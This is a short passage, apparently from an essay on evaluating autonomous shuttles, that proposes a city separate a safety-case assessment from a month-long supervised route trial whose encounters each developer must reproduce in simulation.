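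The city could separate the two decisions. It would first ask an assessor to judge whether each shuttle is safe enough for the planned route, based on whatever form of argument its developer prefers, and drop any that isn't. It could then have the remaining shuttles drive that route for the same month with a safety operator on board, and ask each developer to simulate the same encounters recorded there. A month is far too short to count serious injuries, but the city would see how each shuttle behaves around local bus stops and schools, and whether each simulation matched that behaviour.
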